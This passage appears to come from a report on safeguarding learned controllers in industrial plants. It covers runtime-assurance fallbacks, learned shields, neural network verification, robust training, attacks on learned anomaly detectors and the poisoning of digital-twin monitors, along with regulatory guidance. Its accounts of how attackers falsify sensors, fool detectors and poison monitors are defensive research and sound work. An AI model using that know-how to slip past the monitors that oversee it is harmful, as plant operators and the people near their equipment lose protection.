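Suppose the tank's only thermometer reads 5 degrees too low. The decision module switches to the backup when the thermometer reads 16 degrees, but the tank is actually at 21. The backup applies full cooling, as the engineers proved it would, but their proof, though correct, assumed an accurate thermometer. The temperature keeps rising, and the tank bursts about 25 steps later.

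If the engineers know that the error can't exceed 5 degrees, they can switch to the backup at a reading of 11 instead of 16. The backup then takes over more often, which reduces performance somewhat. No threshold works against an attacker who can set the thermometer's reading to any value.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out how many trustworthy measurements a decision module needs. If an attacker can falsify any q measurements, the module must be able to tell safe states from unsafe ones without any 2q of them. To tolerate one false sensor, it must therefore be able to do without any two.

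Two thermometers are therefore not enough. If one shows 10 degrees and the other 25, either could be false, and no calculation from these two readings can determine whether the tank is safe or beyond recovery. If only one of three thermometers is false, it can be identified because the other two agree.

The result assumes noise-free measurements and a module that never interrupts the complex controller unnecessarily. A more cautious module can switch away from the complex controller whenever the readings could mean that the process is in a dangerous state. It would switch at readings of 10 and 25 degrees, which protects the tank but can interrupt normal work. Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who can push the process close to the threshold can still force a switch.

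He applied the theory to a model of a mobile-phone network. The decision module could tolerate one falsified measurement when it needed the network's full state, and three when it only had to check whether the total load was safe. In another comparison, three counters that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number it could tolerate from two to six. The work is a single-author preprint from a company, and the figures apply only to that model. But the two-thermometer argument holds for any plant, and it is a reason to prefer a few well-protected sensors over many that an attacker can reach.

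Different kinds of sensors protect better than copies of the same one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that different algorithms or sensing methods share fewer ways to fail, so a pattern that fools a camera may not affect a radar. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a safety case for a Simplex design must also consider shared power, processors and communications.

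### Shields made of learned parts

Simplex requires a model of the process and a backup controller that engineers can verify, both of which are hard to get for a walking robot. Xiong and colleagues instead trained a detector on the unsafe states from their attacks on simulated machines, then trained a second controller to return the machine to a state that the detector classified as safe. This shield doesn't require access to the original controller's weights.

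They first tested the shield by attacking the original controller while the shield was ready to intervene. They then aimed a new attack at the shielded controller and compared the number of unsafe states with the number found before. The table shows five of their 20 controllers.

| Simulated machine | Attacks stopped | Fall in unsafe states under a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 100% |
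| F-16 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Four-legged robot, weakest result | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| One-legged hopper, one version | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Humanoid | 91.9% | 22.9% |

For the hopper and the humanoid, the shield stopped more than 90% of attacks on the original controller, but a new attack on the shielded controller still found most of the unsafe states. The second result is more useful for assessing a shield, because a real attacker may know that the shield is there.

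Performance fell by a modest 5.78% on average. Xiong and colleagues do not guarantee safety, because the machine cannot recover from some states and the detector may miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. Their attack moved the machine itself and left the sensor readings accurate. They did not test false readings, which could mislead the detector in the same way as the controller.

### Proofs about networks and loops

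Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Many networks consist of units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units output zero reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

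In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier of this kind, and tested it on the neural version of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, which consists of 45 networks with 300 units each. Reluplex proved several properties of individual networks, including that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network violated a desired property.

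Each of these proofs concerns a single decision, and a series of reasonable decisions can still end badly. The tank controller with a strength of 2.2 always cools a tank that is too hot and heats one that is too cold. A verifier could prove this for every temperature, yet the tank's swings grow by 10% per step.

Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined the whole ACAS Xu loop in 2022. They divided the possible positions and speeds of two aircraft into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see which starting points could lead to one. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, but still found cases where the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The result doesn't apply to ACAS Xu in service, but it shows that properties proved for single networks did not make the loop safe, even without an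 attacker.

Verifiers have since improved a great deal. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks that competing teams and outside groups proposed as tasks. These are some of them:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
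| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

These figures are task sizes, and a tool did not necessarily solve every case. Some of the image tasks changed only one pixel. In the taxiing task, a second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings, so a proof covers only images that this network can produce. Because a false proof is worse than no proof, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

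Closed-loop tasks are much smaller. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine such tasks from a separate 2025 competition. Its adaptive cruise controller has five layers of 20 units, or about 1,800 parameters, and another controller has layers of 100, 100 and 20 units. Many controllers with a few sensor inputs are therefore small enough to attempt, unlike a complete driving program.

Vakhnovskyi's greenhouse network has only 36 parameters, which would be small enough for a verifier to handle easily. However, the network keeps learning, so a proof about its current weights might not hold after they change. A proof covering every permitted value of the PID gains would stay valid longer. To protect against false readings, the proof would also have to account for sensor error.

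### Robust training

Robust training adds manipulated inputs to the training data or penalises large changes in the response. It can reduce performance on ordinary inputs. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported that robust training lowered an image classifier's accuracy on normal pictures from about 95% to 87%, and that the classifier still misclassified more than half of the manipulated pictures.

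The effect of robust training on a controller's normal performance varies greatly. Zhang and colleagues' hopper lost nearly all its normal score when they added attacks to its training, while their humanoid with a smoothed controller scored higher than the original even without an attack. Robust training is therefore worth trying, but the owner still needs a safeguard that works when the training fails.

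### Monitors that learn

A learned monitor, such as the greenhouse's anomaly detector, can catch a fault that nobody has written a rule for, but it also has its own attack surface.

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on learned detectors in a laboratory plant with commercial industrial equipment. The detectors' ability to recognise attacks fell by 17–28% when the attacker had no inside knowledge and by up to 99.95% when the attacker had full knowledge. The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cut the accuracy of detectors for two water test plants by over 50% on average while getting past fixed rule checks. Retraining the detectors on manipulated data generally helped only when the changes to the data were large.

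A monitor that retrains on plant data can also be poisoned. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) tested a physical check against this threat. Their system keeps changing the addresses on a plant's network so that an intruder can't easily map it. Before each change, a learned model of the plant, called a digital twin, predicts whether the change would disturb the process, and the system rejects changes that look unsafe. An attacker who poisons the twin's training data could get a harmful change approved.

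The check compares the twin and the sensors with a law of physics. If 5 cubic metres of water flow into a tank each hour and 3 flow out, the volume must rise by 2. If the level sensor and the twin both show a rise of only 1, somebody may have falsified the readings and trained the twin to predict them. A second rule checks for the opposite pattern, in which the measured flows match the change in volume but the twin's output suddenly differs from the sensor readings. This suggests that the twin is wrong.

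With both rules in place, poisoning succeeded in 12.1% of cases instead of 78.5%. Each figure comes from 100 trials in which the attacker could alter up to 10% of the training records. An attack counted as successful if the poisoned twin approved a change that pushed the plant outside its safe range. The trials used a simulated plant, although Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues trained the twin on records from the Singapore water-treatment test plant.

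The check greatly reduced successful attacks, and it needs no training data. But about one attack in eight still succeeded, and the check doesn't catch an attacker who alters the readings and command records together so that the water volumes still balance. It must also allow for some measurement error, so small falsifications can go undetected.

BALLAST protects the network, not the controller's decisions. An intruder who already knows a controller's real address can still command its valve. The system recorded no safety violations in 50 ordinary simulated runs, but with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 5.8%.

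### The joint guidance of December 2025

In advice to plant owners dated 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies set out four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology (OT) at all, establish ways to govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes. The advice is voluntary. It concentrates on machine learning and language models, so owners must decide whether to extend it to fuzzy rules.

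The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they want owners to decide in advance what drop in performance or safety triggers the switch. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

A conventional fallback avoids the flaws specific to the learned controller, but it doesn't correct the input if it relies on the same false sensor readings. It also helps only if somebody notices that the AI is misbehaving. Checking results against alternative sensors, as the agencies advise, is therefore an important part of the failsafe.

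The agencies also recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the OT network. This works well for software that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi has to send commands back to the valves every few minutes or seconds, so a one-way link can't isolate it. Running the controller on site, without a constant connection to the vendor, is more realistic, and the agencies suggest that owners ask vendors for this option.

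### What owners can add to old equipment

Owners of old equipment often have neither the original rules nor the training data. The table gives a rough assessment based on what each safeguard needs.

| Safeguard | Can the owner add it to an old plant? |
|---|---|
| Thermal fuse, relief valve, or separate sensor with a relay | Usually, because it needs nothing from the controller |
| Limits on set points or commands | Often, in the conventional control system that carries them out |
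| Physical check on readings and commands | Often, if the owner can copy both from the network |
| Simplex backup | Sometimes, with a model of the process and a way to switch the actuator |
| Exhaustive test of fuzzy rules | Only if the owner can get the rules |
| Formal verification or robust training | Rarely without the supplier's help |

Supervisory systems are the easiest to contain. For example, a fuzzy kiln controller that only changes set points sends them to conventional controllers, where an engineer can limit each one to a sensible range without changing the fuzzy software.

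A Simplex backup is more work, but it doesn't need a powerful computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the design as suited to real-time systems with limited resources. BALLAST leaves the existing controllers unchanged too, because the network equipment translates the addresses. The equipment has to support this, though.

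People who use insulin pumps or drive ordinary cars can't add most of these safeguards, because the manufacturer controls the software and changes may need a regulator's approval. They still have some independent checks. A finger-prick test measures glucose without the pump's sensor, and a driver can see a lane that the car has misread, if there is time to look.
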